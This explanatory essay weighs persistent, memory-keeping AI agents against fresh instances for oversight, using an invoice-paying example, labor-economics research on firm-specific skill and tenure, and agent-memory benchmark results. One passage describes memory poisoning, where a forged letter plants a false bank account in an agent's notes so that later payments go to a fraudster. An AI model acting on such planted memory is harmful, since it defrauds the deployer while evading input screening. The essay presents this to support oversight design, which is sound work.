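# Persistent learning agents or disposable instances: the trade-off for safety and oversight

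## What a persistent agent keeps and a fresh instance lacks

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account or a payment system, so that it can carry out tasks as well as write text. The deployer is the organization that puts the agent to work, and the developer, often a different company, is the one that trained the model. A deployer has to decide how much of an agent's experience to keep. It can start a new copy for every task and discard it afterwards, or it can let one agent accumulate experience for months. The choice affects how good the agent becomes at its job and how well anyone can predict, check and correct what it does.

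Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to handle about forty supplier invoices a day. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order. If the amounts match, it pays. If they differ, it holds the invoice and asks a clerk. In March a haulage firm bills €1,020 for a job ordered at €1,000. The agent holds the invoice, and the clerk replies that the firm's contract allows a fuel surcharge of up to 2 percent until the end of September, so the agent should pay. If the company runs a new copy of the agent for each invoice, that copy pays and disappears, and when the surcharge appears again the following week, another copy asks the clerk the same question. If the company runs one agent for the whole year, the clerk may only have to explain the surcharge once.

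The copy that handles a single invoice is a *fresh instance*. The company starts it from an approved state for one task and discards it afterwards. The agent that works all year is a *persistent agent*, meaning its behavior depends on state carried over from earlier tasks. State here means anything stored or left in place that can affect what the agent does next.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of research on such systems, uses "always-on" to mean much the same as "persistent". It defines an always-on agent as one whose policy (its way of choosing what to do) at time *t* depends on state it accumulated before *t*, and not only on the current prompt or task. The agent must keep an identity across sessions and restarts, maintain lasting state of its own that it can change, and be able to use that state in later actions. Running time is irrelevant, so the definition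 includes an agent that wakes once a day and consults last month's notes but excludes one that runs around the clock and wipes everything between requests.

### The parts that hold information

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. In most products the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The model works from the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at one time. For the invoice agent, the window holds the company's instructions, the invoice, the purchase order, the clerk's reply and the agent's own working, none of which changes the weights. *Using agent memory*, the AI developer Anthropic's documentation for a service on which companies run agents, states that by default each session starts with a fresh context, and whatever the agent built up disappears when the session ends.

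A *memory store*, which is a set of files or a database outside the model, gets around this by letting an agent write down what it has learned and read it later. Anthropic's version is a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as an ordinary folder. The agent reads and edits the documents with the same tools it uses for any other file, and the software adds the folder's location to the agent's instructions.

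Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder of instructions for one kind of work, sometimes with scripts that the agent can run. Only the name and description of each skill are in the context window from the start. The agent opens the main file if the task seems to call for it, and further files only if it needs them. The furniture maker might write a skill for invoices in foreign currencies, with a script that converts the amounts. The agent can run the script without reading it into the window, so someone who wants to know what the agent did may have to read the script as well as the transcript. People can write skills by hand, but Anthropic also advises users to have the agent record its successful approaches and common mistakes in them. The skill files then become part of the agent's memory store.

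### One lesson, from correction to payment

The clerk's reply about the surcharge enters the context window as text. The agent can use it for the rest of that session, so if the haulier's next invoice were 1.5 percent over its order, the agent could pay it without asking. But if the session ended here, the agent would lose what it had learned.

The agent opens its file on the haulier and adds the line "fuel surcharge up to 2 percent, approved, pay." The note is reasonable but omits the end-of-September date. An agent that condenses what it learned has to drop something, and Ding and colleagues count it as a memory failure that a summary can lose a date or identifier that a later action needs.

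In April the haulier sends another invoice. A new session begins with nothing in the window about surcharges, so the agent looks through the folder and opens the file, which adds the line from March to the window. This step can fail. The agent may not look, or may open the wrong file. It may also open the right one along with so much other text that the line has little effect, since models tend to underuse information in the middle of a long input. This time retrieval works, and the agent treats the surcharge as approved and pays €1,018 against an order for €1,000 without telling the clerk.

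In October the agent does the same. The surcharge clause has expired but the note is still there, so the company overpays the haulier until somebody notices.

### Where a lesson can lodge

*Continual learning* is improvement from experience after deployment. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues classify it by whether the change is in the current session, an external store, or the weights. The surcharge lesson was kept in the session and then in the store, but never in the weights. The location determines who can read the lesson and what it takes to remove it.

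In a *reset*, the deployer returns the agent to its approved starting state and discards everything it has accumulated. Ending a session has the same effect if the agent learns only within a session. The clerk's correction is readable in the transcript, and it stops having any effect when the session closes. But an agent with persistent state can keep material from a session after it ends. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) separates persistent state, such as configuration files, credentials and permissions, from ephemeral state, such as pending tasks, session history and tool output, and warns that memory updates can turn ephemeral state into persistent state. The agent made session material persistent in this way when it wrote its note in March.

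A lesson in a store survives the end of the session, so to reset the agent, the deployer must also empty the store or restore the contents it approved. A plain-text store is easy to inspect, however. In Anthropic's service, people can read, edit and delete individual entries, and every change creates a dated version. The clerk could open the haulier's file in October, see the line and add the missing date. But Ding and colleagues point out that the content of a deleted record can remain in summaries the agent made from it. If the agent had meanwhile written in a general file that hauliers may bill 2 percent over the order, deleting the original note would leave this broader and worse rule in place.

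Lessons stored in weights are the hardest to inspect, because each one is a slight shift across a great many numbers, with no line of text that someone could find and correct. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that a deployer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. A deployer with a saved copy of the earlier weights can reload it, but loses every good lesson since then along with the bad one. This is one reason some designers store what an agent learns in readable files or limit how much an update can change the agent.

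According to the same Oxford piece, continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models as of January 2026. The coding company Cursor comes close to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's work with its Composer model, turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts all the weights, runs tests to catch regressions and releases the result, as often as every five hours. This is still far from an invoice agent that updates itself after each correction, because the lessons come from many users at once and each new version is tested before anyone relies on it. Even so, a company that opens a new session every morning on a model like this gets an empty context window and, quite possibly, different weights from the day before. Discarding everything from its own sessions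 doesn't prevent this, because the developer updates the model.

### What persists besides memory

Suppose the furniture maker closes the session in October, empties the memory store and confirms that the weights never changed. The agent now remembers nothing, but much is still in place.

The agent still has permissions. Over the summer the clerk may have raised the amount it can pay without approval from €2,000 to €5,000, and that limit is stored in the payment system rather than in the agent's notes. The agent also has credentials, such as the access token for the company's bank account. Ding and colleagues warn that a token can remain valid after the consent that justified it has ended, and that a permission granted for one purpose can come to cover another. The agent has open commitments too. It promised a timber supplier an answer by Friday, and it is halfway through a dispute over damaged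 hinges. A scheduled reminder may be due to restart it next Tuesday. The agent, the clerk and perhaps other agents also make entries in shared records such as the ledger, and other people have since relied on those records.

Although none of this is memory in the ordinary sense, Ding and colleagues include it in an agent's persistent state because it shapes or authorizes what the agent does next. They treat completed actions separately, as consequences in the world that the agent can't undo by forgetting them. For example, the overpayments to the haulier would still be in the haulier's bank account if the agent forgot making them.

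Clearing the agent's memory can make this worse, because the timber supplier still expects an answer on Friday and the agent no longer has a record of promising one. Restoring an agent from a saved point carries a related risk. Ding and colleagues report that the restored agent words its requests slightly differently the second time, so the outside system treats them as new and may carry out the same action twice. An agent that pays bills could therefore pay the same bill twice.

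### Why forgetting makes the safety argument short

An agent that resets after each task is easier to vouch for because, as Ding and colleagues describe it, its designers have only a single episode to reason about. If the current input is clean and the agent's current actions are within its permissions, the agent is well behaved, whatever happened last week. The furniture maker needs only a few checks, such as whether someone has hidden instructions in the invoice and whether the payment system will refuse an amount above the limit. Earlier tests also remain informative, because with fixed weights and instructions, the copy that opens an invoice in October starts out identical to the one the company tested in January. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes this point about models in general, noting that when the weights are frozen, people use the same model that evaluators tested.

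The October episode passes all of those checks. The invoice contains no hidden instructions, the amount is under the limit, and the agent has permission to pay. The agent overpaid because of a line it wrote in March.

A dishonest outsider could exploit the same gap. Suppose a forged letter reaches the agent in May, announcing that the haulier has changed banks, and the agent copies the new account number into its notes. In July the real haulier sends a real invoice and the agent pays the forger. Screening July's input would find nothing, because the false account number was already in the agent's notes. Anyone vouching for the persistent agent therefore has to answer for everything it has read and written since it started, and for who was able to influence it. Ding and colleagues accordingly ask that a system with consequential state also be able to show what it knew, when it knew it and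 why it acted, which they call temporal accountability.

A fresh instance can still be unsafe. An error in its approved instructions recurs in every copy, forty times a day, and Ding and colleagues call the forgetful agent safe only "in a narrow sense" and useless for work that builds over time. They also answer the objection that elaborate controls would be wasted because most of what agents store is disposable. Controls matter, they argue, where an agent both keeps state and acts on it with real consequences. That seems right. An agent that remembers whom to pay needs its notes supervised closely, but many agents store only things like a user's preference for short emails, and their notes probably need little supervision.

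### Degrees of persistence

Most deployers have options between total recall and none. A fresh instance can read a shared store, and it then matters who writes to that store. Anthropic lets a deployer attach a store to a session as read-only, so that the software rejects any attempt by the agent to change it. Anthropic suggests attaching one read-only store of standards and conventions to many sessions. Copies that share such a store are still fresh instances because the store is part of their approved starting state. Ding and colleagues' definition likewise excludes an agent that only reads a curated collection.

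If those copies have permission to write, each one still ends after its invoice, but the next reads what it left behind. The series as a whole then behaves like a persistent agent, even though no single copy runs for more than a few minutes. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the document verification company Wisedocs has agents that use memory carried across sessions to spot and remember recurring problems in documents, including some that Wisedocs had not thought of. Such unanticipated lessons are a large part of the appeal of these systems, but nobody can approve them in advance.

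This kind of shared memory is becoming a common product feature. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, has given AI agents their own identities and a collective memory (Dotson, *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, 2026). OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer, goes further. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), it loads files on its memory, identity and skills at every session and updates them itself as it learns, and it has full access to the computer and connections to email and financial platforms.

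As a compromise, the furniture maker could run a fresh instance for each invoice and let every instance read a file of supplier notes that only the clerk can edit. The file would include the surcharge and its end date, and a forged letter could not add a new bank account unless it fooled the clerk too. But the clerk would have to write and update notes on every supplier, and the file would contain only what the clerk had noticed.

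## Firm-specific skill and the returns to tenure in human work

The clerk who would write those supplier notes had to learn about the suppliers herself. She can keep a ledger, a skill any company would pay for. She also knows that a particular haulage firm may add a fuel surcharge until the end of September, which is worth money only to the furniture maker. Economists call this second kind of knowledge *firm-specific human capital*, skill that raises a worker's output at one employer but not at others. The more of it a job requires, the more an employer loses by replacing an experienced worker with a new one. A deployer that discards its agent after every task accepts a similar loss each time. Labor economists have tried since the 1960s to measure how much people gain from staying with one employer. They still disagree about the effect on pay, but the evidence on output is clearer.

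### Who pays for training

When a worker learns on the job, someone bears the cost of the lost time and early mistakes. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, argued that who bears it depends on where the skill is useful. General training raises a worker's output equally at many employers, while specific training raises it only at the company that provides the training. Most jobs involve both, but the pure cases are easier to follow in numbers.

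Suppose an untrained clerk produces €40,000 a year at any company, and competition between employers makes that her wage. Training takes up part of her first year and reduces her output to €32,000, so it costs €8,000. In her second year she produces €52,000, and then she retires. A euro next year is worth as much as a euro today.

If the training is in bookkeeping, other companies can also get €52,000 of work from her and will offer her that much. The furniture maker has to match them, so it earns nothing from training her and won't contribute to the cost. In the first year it pays her the €32,000 she produces. The clerk bears the whole cost of €8,000 and collects the whole gain of €12,000.

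If the clerk learned about the furniture maker's own suppliers, she still produces €52,000 there in the second year but only €40,000 anywhere else. The company could bear the full cost of training by paying her €40,000 in both years. It would expect to make €12,000 on her in the second year, but she would have no reason to stay. If she left for a job closer to home, the company would lose its investment. The clerk could instead bear the full cost by accepting €32,000 in the first year and earning €52,000 in the second. The company would then make nothing on her in the second year, so it could let her go in the first slow month without losing anything. Becker argues that they share both the cost and the gain.

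| | General training | Specific training, shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Output in year one | €32,000 | €32,000 |
| Wage in year one | €32,000 | €36,000 |
| Output in year two at the furniture maker | €52,000 | €52,000 |
| Output in year two elsewhere | €52,000 | €40,000 |
| Wage in year two | €52,000 | €46,000 |
| Clerk's loss if the job ends after year one | none | €6,000 |
| Company's loss if the job ends after year one | none | €6,000 |

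With specific training, the clerk and the company each invest €4,000 and get back €6,000. If the job ends after a year, the clerk goes back to earning €40,000 instead of €46,000. The company loses the €6,000 it would have made on her, because an untrained replacement would cost as much as they produce. In *Do Wages Rise With Job Seniority?*, Altonji and Shakotko (1985) explain that, under this theory, the worker's share of the investment makes her pay rise with tenure, and the employer's share makes it less likely to lay her off. Both sides therefore have a reason to continue the job even when business or outside offers fluctuate.

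The example splits everything in half, but other splits are possible. Masanori Hashimoto's *Firm-Specific Human Capital as a Shared Investment* (1981) attributes the shares to the difficulty of agreeing on what a worker is worth. The company and the clerk settle next year's wage in advance, when neither knows exactly how productive she will be or what another employer might offer. Say they settle on €46,000. If a rival then offers her €48,000, the value of what she would produce there, she leaves, although she would have produced €52,000 by staying. If orders fall and she is worth only €44,000 to the furniture maker, it dismisses her, although she can produce only €40,000 elsewhere. Either way, €4,000 of output is lost. They could have prevented this by renegotiating, but only if each could check the other's figures. A higher second-year wage makes the clerk less likely to quit but the company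 more likely to dismiss her, so the best split depends on which risk is greater.

Edward Lazear questioned whether much skill is specific in Becker's sense. In *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (2003) he proposed that each skill is general, and that employers differ only in the weight they put on each. Suppose the clerk scores 60 at import paperwork and 40 at bookkeeping. The furniture maker buys most of its timber abroad, so it gives paperwork a weight of 80 percent and bookkeeping 20 percent, and her output there is 56. Her output would be 54 at a toy importer with weights of 70 and 30 percent, and 42 at a bakery with weights of 10 and 90 percent. Moving to the toy importer would barely reduce her output, while moving to the bakery would reduce it by a quarter, even though her skills would be the same.

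On this view, how specific a skill is depends on the other jobs available. A clerk who leaves a job loses little in a port city full of importers but a lot in a small inland town. This view probably describes most of what an accounts clerk knows. Knowledge of the fuel surcharge fits Becker's description better, since it is hard to think of another employer who would value it.

### Why economists dispute the effect of tenure on pay

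If specific skill matters, and workers get a share of the gain, pay should rise with time at one employer. Economists have mostly looked for it with an equation for the logarithm of pay:

ln(wage) = *a* + *f*(tenure) + *g*(experience) + *u*

Here *f* is the part of pay that grows with years at the current employer, *g* is the part that grows with years of work anywhere, and *u* is everything else. Small changes in the logarithm are close to percentage changes, so 0.05 means about 5 percent. The *return to tenure* is the gain in pay or output that time with one employer causes, apart from general experience. For pay, *f* would measure this return if *u* were unrelated to how long people stay with an employer.

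Workers with long tenure can earn more than others even if tenure doesn't raise wages. Two clerks, for example, might each earn a fixed wage. One has a job that suits her, earns €50,000 and stays for ten years. The other has a job that doesn't suit him, earns €40,000 and leaves after one. In a survey of such workers, those with long tenure will tend to earn more, but an economist who attributes this to tenure will be wrong, since neither clerk ever got a raise. Altonji and Shakotko add that people with more drive may both earn more and quit less, which would produce the same pattern.

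Some errors instead make tenure look less valuable than it is. People with long tenure change jobs only if the new employer pays enough to make up for what they give up, so the pay of job changers understates the value of tenure. A company also tends to pay bonuses and hire in the same good years, so its average tenure falls just as its pay rises. When Snell, Martins and colleagues controlled for this in German and Portuguese data in 2018, the estimated return to tenure rose by 20 to 40 percent.

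Tenure is hard to separate from experience. A clerk who stays in her job for another year gains a year of both. If her pay rises by 4 percent, tenure could explain all of the increase or none of it, and watching her for longer doesn't help because both keep rising together. Only people who change jobs have more experience than tenure, and they are not a random group.

Topel (1990), in *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages*, used these job changers to split the total. Pay growth within jobs gives the combined effect of a year of tenure and a year of experience. The starting pay of new hires with different amounts of experience gives the effect of experience alone, since they have no tenure yet. The difference is the return to tenure. But experienced people have had longer to find a job that suits them, so their starting pay partly reflects a better match. This overstates the effect of experience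 and understates that of tenure, so Topel called his result a lower bound. He found that ten years with one employer raised the pay of a typical American man by over 25 percent, and he read this as what such a man would lose if his job ended for reasons outside his control.

Altonji and Shakotko dealt with match quality in another way. They replaced a worker's tenure in each year with its distance from the worker's average tenure over the observed years of that job. For a worker observed in years one to five, these distances run from −2 to +2. They sum to zero in every job, so they are uncorrelated with anything about the worker or the match that stays constant. In the 1985 draft, the first year of tenure raised pay by about 5 percent, but some of that gain later faded, leaving a total effect of only 3 percent after ten years. Ten years of general experience raised pay by 32 percent. Their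 preferred estimate of the ten-year tenure effect later became 0.066 in the logarithm of pay, or about 7 percent. The method doesn't correct for the link between experience and match quality, so it probably underestimates the effect of tenure, though Altonji and Shakotko judged the error small.

Both studies used the same long-running survey of American households, so the gap between 7 and 25 percent had to come from the methods. Altonji and Williams (2005), in *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?*, traced it to three of Topel's choices: he paired each wage with tenure from a different year, used a separate survey to remove the general growth in wages, and used a different estimator. From the same data, Altonji and Williams estimated a return of 0.11, or about 12 percent over ten years, and they thought the wage measure used in all three studies probably made even that too high.

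None of these estimates separates the employer from the industry. A clerk who moves from one furniture maker to another keeps what she knows about timber prices and customs codes. In *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile*, Parent added years in the industry to the equation, and the return to tenure almost vanished. The result held whether he defined industries broadly or narrowly, although tenure still had a positive effect in some occupations and a negative one in others. Derek Neal tested this more directly in 1995 by studying people who had lost their jobs. Those who found work in the same industry kept much of the extra pay from their old tenure, and those who switched industries lost far more. If the skill had been specific to the old employer, both groups should have lost that extra pay.

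*Returns to Tenure* (Theodoropoulos and Singleton, 2026) reviews 47 published studies from the United States and twelve other countries. The estimated pay gain from up to ten years with one employer ranges from close to zero to nearly 30 percent. Many estimates lie between 0 and 5 percent, and a few are negative. Some of this spread reflects real differences between countries and periods. But the studies also differ in whether they count bonuses and overtime, whom they include and which comparison they use, so they often measure different things.

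Theodoropoulos and Singleton showed the problem by applying two standard ways of removing match quality to the same British payroll records, which covered about 154,000 jobs between 2005 and 2020. Altonji and Shakotko's method gave a wage gain of about 6.5 percent after ten years of tenure. When they instead gave each combination of worker and employer its own baseline, they found no effect distinguishable from zero until about twenty years, when it turned slightly negative. Both methods are respectable, and more data of the same kind would not settle which is right.

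### Why pay is a poor guide to skill

Theodoropoulos and Singleton warn that even a sound estimate of the return to tenure may not measure firm-specific skill, because pay can rise with tenure for many other reasons. An employer that can't watch its staff closely may underpay them at first and overpay them later, so that they have something to lose if caught shirking. It may also promise rising pay to attract people who intend to stay, or share its profits with long-serving staff. Workers may also learn from good colleagues during their time in a job, gaining skills that would be useful anywhere.

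It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude from a low return in pay that specific skill is absent. In the worked example, the clerk's output rises from €32,000 to €52,000, or more than 60 percent, while her pay rises from €36,000 to €46,000, or 28 percent. If she had few other employers to choose from, the company could keep still more of the gain, and her pay might hardly rise at all. Adda and Dustmann, whose 2023 estimates are among the lowest in the review, say that their own results do not show that specific skill is absent.

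The dispute about wages therefore matters less to an employer than to a worker. An employer deciding how long to keep a worker wants to know how much more she produces as she stays, and her wage shows only how they split the value of what she produces.

### Evidence from measured output

Few employers record what each person produces, and those that do tend to run simple operations. *Productivity Changes without Formal Training* (Weiss, 1994) uses records for about 2,000 newly hired production workers at three plants of a large telecommunications manufacturer. Engineers had set an expected output for each job, so Weiss could follow individuals from month to month. The table gives the median change in a worker's output.

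| Months on the job | Plant A, hired 1977 | Plant A, hired 1979 | Plant B | Plant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to second | 10.8% | 18.5% | 45.2% | 35.4% |
| Second to third | 2.0% | 2.0% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Third to fourth | 0.8% | 0.8% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Fourth to fifth | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Fifth to sixth | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Workers at every plant had almost stopped improving by the sixth month. Those at Plant C, which assembled large computers and had the most complicated jobs, leveled off as soon as the others did. Plant B had the simplest jobs and the largest gains, which Weiss connects with its managers' reputation for pressing people to work fast. So the figures measure effort as well as learning. They may also understate what people could have done, because workers often discourage each other from exceeding the expected pace.

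Industrial engineers have long known that production costs fall by 10 to 30 percent each time a manufacturer's total output to date doubles, and the usual explanation is that workers learn by doing. The workers Weiss studied stopped improving after half a year, so the continuing gains at their plants must have had another source. One possible source is sorting, since most of the workers who quit had started with low output. Another is that the company itself learns, for example by improving its procedures, and new workers benefit without any tenure of their own.

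*Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) followed 1,225 windshield installers at Safelite, an American company, from their first month, using records of how many windshields each one fitted. After a year, their output was 53 percent higher than when they started. Shaw and Lazear compared each installer with his own earlier record, so the departure of weak performers doesn't inflate this figure. If they had compared new installers with experienced ones, as many wage studies do, output would have appeared to rise over 50 percent more steeply in the early months.

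Safelite was changing from hourly pay to a rate per windshield at the time, which allowed a direct comparison of pay and output. Installers on hourly pay produced 62 percent more after a year, but their pay did not rise in the first nineteen months, so payroll data alone would not have shown that they had learned anything. Hourly pay then kept rising even after output peaked in the second year. Over the long run, output fell from 2.9 to 2 windshields a day among installers on the piece rate and from 2.2 to 1.6 among those on hourly pay. Shaw and Lazear think boredom and falling effort explain the decline better than lost skill does.

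The data from these two workplaces don't show how much of the learning was firm-specific. Someone who has learned to fit windshields at Safelite can fit them for a competitor, and Shaw and Lazear had no records from other companies. Their 53 percent figure is a new hire's gain over a year from skills of every kind, and some of the new hires may have fitted windshields before.

### How much a newcomer's experience can replace

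Isolating firm-specific skill requires knowing how an experienced outsider performs on arrival. In *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*, Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2022) surveyed managers and owners at 2,747 Danish companies about the most common occupation at each company. They asked how many years a new employee aged 35 or over with no relevant background would need before further time there brought no substantial gain. They then asked the same about new employees with one or two years of relevant experience, three or four, and so on.

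Of the managers, 48.5 percent said one year was enough for a beginner, 13.9 percent said two years, 27.4 percent said three or four, and 10.2 percent said five or more. Jobs that need a high level of knowledge took an average of 2.9 years and unskilled manual work took 1.5, but companies differed widely within each occupation. The same job title can evidently involve much more local learning at one employer than at another.

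Experience elsewhere shortened the time a newcomer needed but never eliminated it. The next table shows the average number of years until a new employee is fully productive, with jobs grouped by how long they take to learn from scratch.

| Relevant experience on arrival | All jobs | One-year jobs | Three- to four-year jobs | Jobs of five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
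| 1–2 years | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 3–4 years | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 5–9 years | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 years or more | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

In the jobs that take longest to learn, most of the skill is portable, since a beginner needs almost six years and a veteran from another company needs about one. In jobs that take a beginner a year, the veteran still needs six months, so half of the learning time is specific to the employer. A job can be quick to learn and still require a good deal of local knowledge. The furniture maker's accounts office may be like this, since a good bookkeeper would manage the ledger on the first day but spend months learning what each supplier has agreed to.

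Caplin and colleagues also asked what the companies would pay each kind of newcomer, and estimated from the answers that output grows with tenure two to three times as fast as pay. In one-year jobs the yearly gain from tenure is 10.8 percent in output and 4.8 percent in pay, and in jobs of five years or more, 3.0 percent and 1.1 percent. These estimates deserve less confidence than the answers about time, because they depend on a model in which pay and output balance over the expected length of a job, and on an assumption about how generously companies pay at the start. The answers about time depend only on the managers' judgment. Managers may misjudge, but their answers about occupations and starting pay agreed well with government records, and they constantly have to decide whether someone is up to speed.

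Gagliardi, Grinza and Rycx's 2023 analysis of Belgian company accounts points to a similar pattern. Companies whose staff had longer tenure produced more, though each further year added less, and the effect was stronger where the work was routine. This fits the Danish finding that simple jobs bring larger gains per year, but for a shorter time.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Heart surgeons are a good test of firm-specific skill. As highly trained professionals who take their expertise with them, they might be expected to depend little on where they work, and many of them operate at more than one hospital in the same period. Economists can therefore compare the same surgeon at two hospitals without waiting for a job change, during which the surgeon would also gain general experience. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*,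 used records of more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30 percent of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital.

Earlier research had established that surgeons who operate more often lose fewer patients. Huckman and Pisano split each surgeon's operations in the previous quarter into those at the same hospital and those elsewhere. They measured performance by whether the patient died in the hospital, adjusting for how ill the patient was beforehand. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in operations at the same hospital went with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the risk of death, almost a fifth of the 1.8 percent base rate. A similar increase in operations at other hospitals went with a fall of 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

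So practice seems to have helped mainly where it took place. A surgeon operates with an anesthesiologist, nurses and technicians who usually work for a single hospital, and a team whose members know each other well can often do a procedure with little talking. Another possible explanation is that hospitals give their best staff to the surgeons who bring in the most patients. Huckman and Pisano tried to allow for this by including each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations. Practice at the same hospital still mattered, but the difference from practice elsewhere became statistically weak. The published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006), describes the evidence for familiarity as preliminary.

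They also could not separate the effect of learning from the effect of fit. Some surgeons and teams may have suited each other from the first day, and a surgeon may choose to operate more often where things go well. The wage studies have the same problem, because good matches last longer. The result is therefore stronger evidence that performance depends on the combination of person and workplace than that this dependence grows with time.

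Later work has confirmed that the combination of surgeon and hospital matters, but has not resolved that question. Huesch (2011), in *Provider-hospital "fit" and patient outcomes*, examined 12,983 bypass admissions in Massachusetts and found that the pairing affected patients beyond the separate effects of surgeon and hospital, although differences between patients generally mattered most. A much larger study, *Single Versus Multi-Center Surgeons' Risk-Adjusted Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Procedural Outcomes*, covers over 540,000 American operations and compares actual deaths with the number predicted from the patients' condition. For surgeons who worked at several hospitals, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 1.01 at their main hospital and 1.17 at the others. Part of that gap may exist because the secondary hospitals were worse for everyone, which Huckman and Pisano controlled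 for but a simple comparison of ratios does not.

Huckman and Pisano calculated what would happen if every Pennsylvania surgeon who split operations between hospitals moved them all to one. About 1,400 patients a year would change hospitals, and annual deaths would fall by about 12, from roughly 600. If a surgeon had been splitting operations 60 to 40, mortality among their patients would fall by about a tenth. That is a serious difference for a patient, but most of a surgeon's skill evidently carries over from one hospital to another.

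### What an employer gains from a longer stay

Measured output is the evidence to rely on when deciding how long to keep a worker, and the Safelite figures allow a rough estimate of how much tenure matters. Suppose an installer starts at 100 units of output, rises steadily to 153 over the first year and stays there. If the company replaced its installers with new hires every month, average output would be about 102. It would be 127 if they stayed for one year, 140 for two, 148 for five and 150 for ten. Extending tenure from one month to two years therefore adds 38 units, while extending it from five years to ten adds fewer than 3. Real installers learned fastest in the first few months and slowed down after the second year, so the advantage of very long stays is even smaller. The calculation also leaves out any downside of long tenure, such as fraud by trusted employees.

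Other jobs would give a longer curve of the same general shape. In a 2022 thesis, N. Ding analyzed Norwegian records and found that even the pay gains from tenure come mostly in the first years of a job. In the slowest tenth of the Danish jobs, by contrast, beginners are still improving in their fifth year, so replacing them every two years would lose much of the skill they could have gained. Returns to tenure also differ between employers. Hoeck estimated them separately for each company and concluded that the differences come from the companies themselves rather than from which workers they hire.

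The loss from replacing a worker also depends on who is available to take over. The Safelite calculation assumes that every replacement starts at the level of the company's usual new hire, but an employer can sometimes find someone better prepared. An experienced outsider would cut the learning time by half in a job that takes a beginner one year to learn, and by about four-fifths in one that takes six years. The remaining time goes to learning things that nobody outside the company knows. Even a very good new bookkeeper at the furniture maker will have to ask about the haulier's surcharge unless the last one wrote it down. If the worker is software, the company may be able to copy what the last one learned.

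## How much AI agents gain from accumulated experience

Researchers can measure how much an agent gains from experience more easily than how much a worker does, because nobody can put the same worker through the same tasks both with and without her memory of earlier ones. A researcher can come close to this with an agent by running it through a series of tasks while it keeps what it learns, then running a copy through the same tasks that forgets everything after each one. The model, tools and tasks are the same in both runs, so any difference beyond chance comes from the accumulated experience.

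Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, express this as a formula. The gain on task *t* is

*g*(*t*) = *r*(*t*, with experience) − *r*(*t*, without experience)

where *r* is the agent's score. A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels out. To compare different kinds of work, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement. If fresh instances handle 60 of 100 invoices correctly and a persistent agent handles 70, the gain is 10 out of a possible 40, or 25 percent.

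Their benchmark covers six kinds of work, each with patterns that a model can't know from training but can discover. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. It has a budget of 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database is reorganized, which makes some of what the agent has learned wrong. Across all six kinds of work, the best system achieved 25.4 percent of the available improvement. Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback.

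Asawa and colleagues chose tasks that reward experience, so their results indicate how well agents learn when there is a lot to learn. Agents may have less to learn in an ordinary job.

### Office work on three software platforms

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested agents on tasks closer to ordinary office work, typically creating an incident report, filtering a list or ordering a tablet from a catalog. The researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT support and other internal services. Their 729 tasks cover ServiceNow's own platform, GitLab (where programmers store and review code) and ERPNext (a less common system for accounts, stock and orders). The agent types commands into a terminal and sends requests to the platform's API, its interface for other programs. A program then checks for the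 right records or the right answer.

In the memory experiment, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, through all the tasks with a folder for its notes. They reset the platform before every task, so only the folder carried over. They compared the results with those of the same model starting fresh each time.

| | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 330 | 192 | 207 |
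| Success without memory | 73.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% |
| Change in success with memory | +3.4 points | +1.6 points | +5.3 points |
| Cost per task without memory | $0.78 | $0.28 | $0.46 |
| Cost per task with memory | $0.44 | $0.31 | $0.35 |
| Skill files written | 11 | 2 | 25 |

Agents with notes completed about 11 more tasks on ServiceNow, 11 on ERPNext and 3 on GitLab. The effect on cost was larger, with cost per task falling by 43.7 percent on ServiceNow and 23.9 percent on ERPNext, although it rose slightly on GitLab. An agent needs only one or two steps to check its folder of notes, while without notes it has to rediscover how the platform works every time by sending requests and reading the errors.

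The procedure in a skill file is usually a single request. Most of the text records what the agent learned about pitfalls and names, such as which API field corresponds to which label on the screen, which values the platform accepts, and which addresses exist. In ERPNext, for example, switching on the "sales order required" setting lets users create invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the name suggests.

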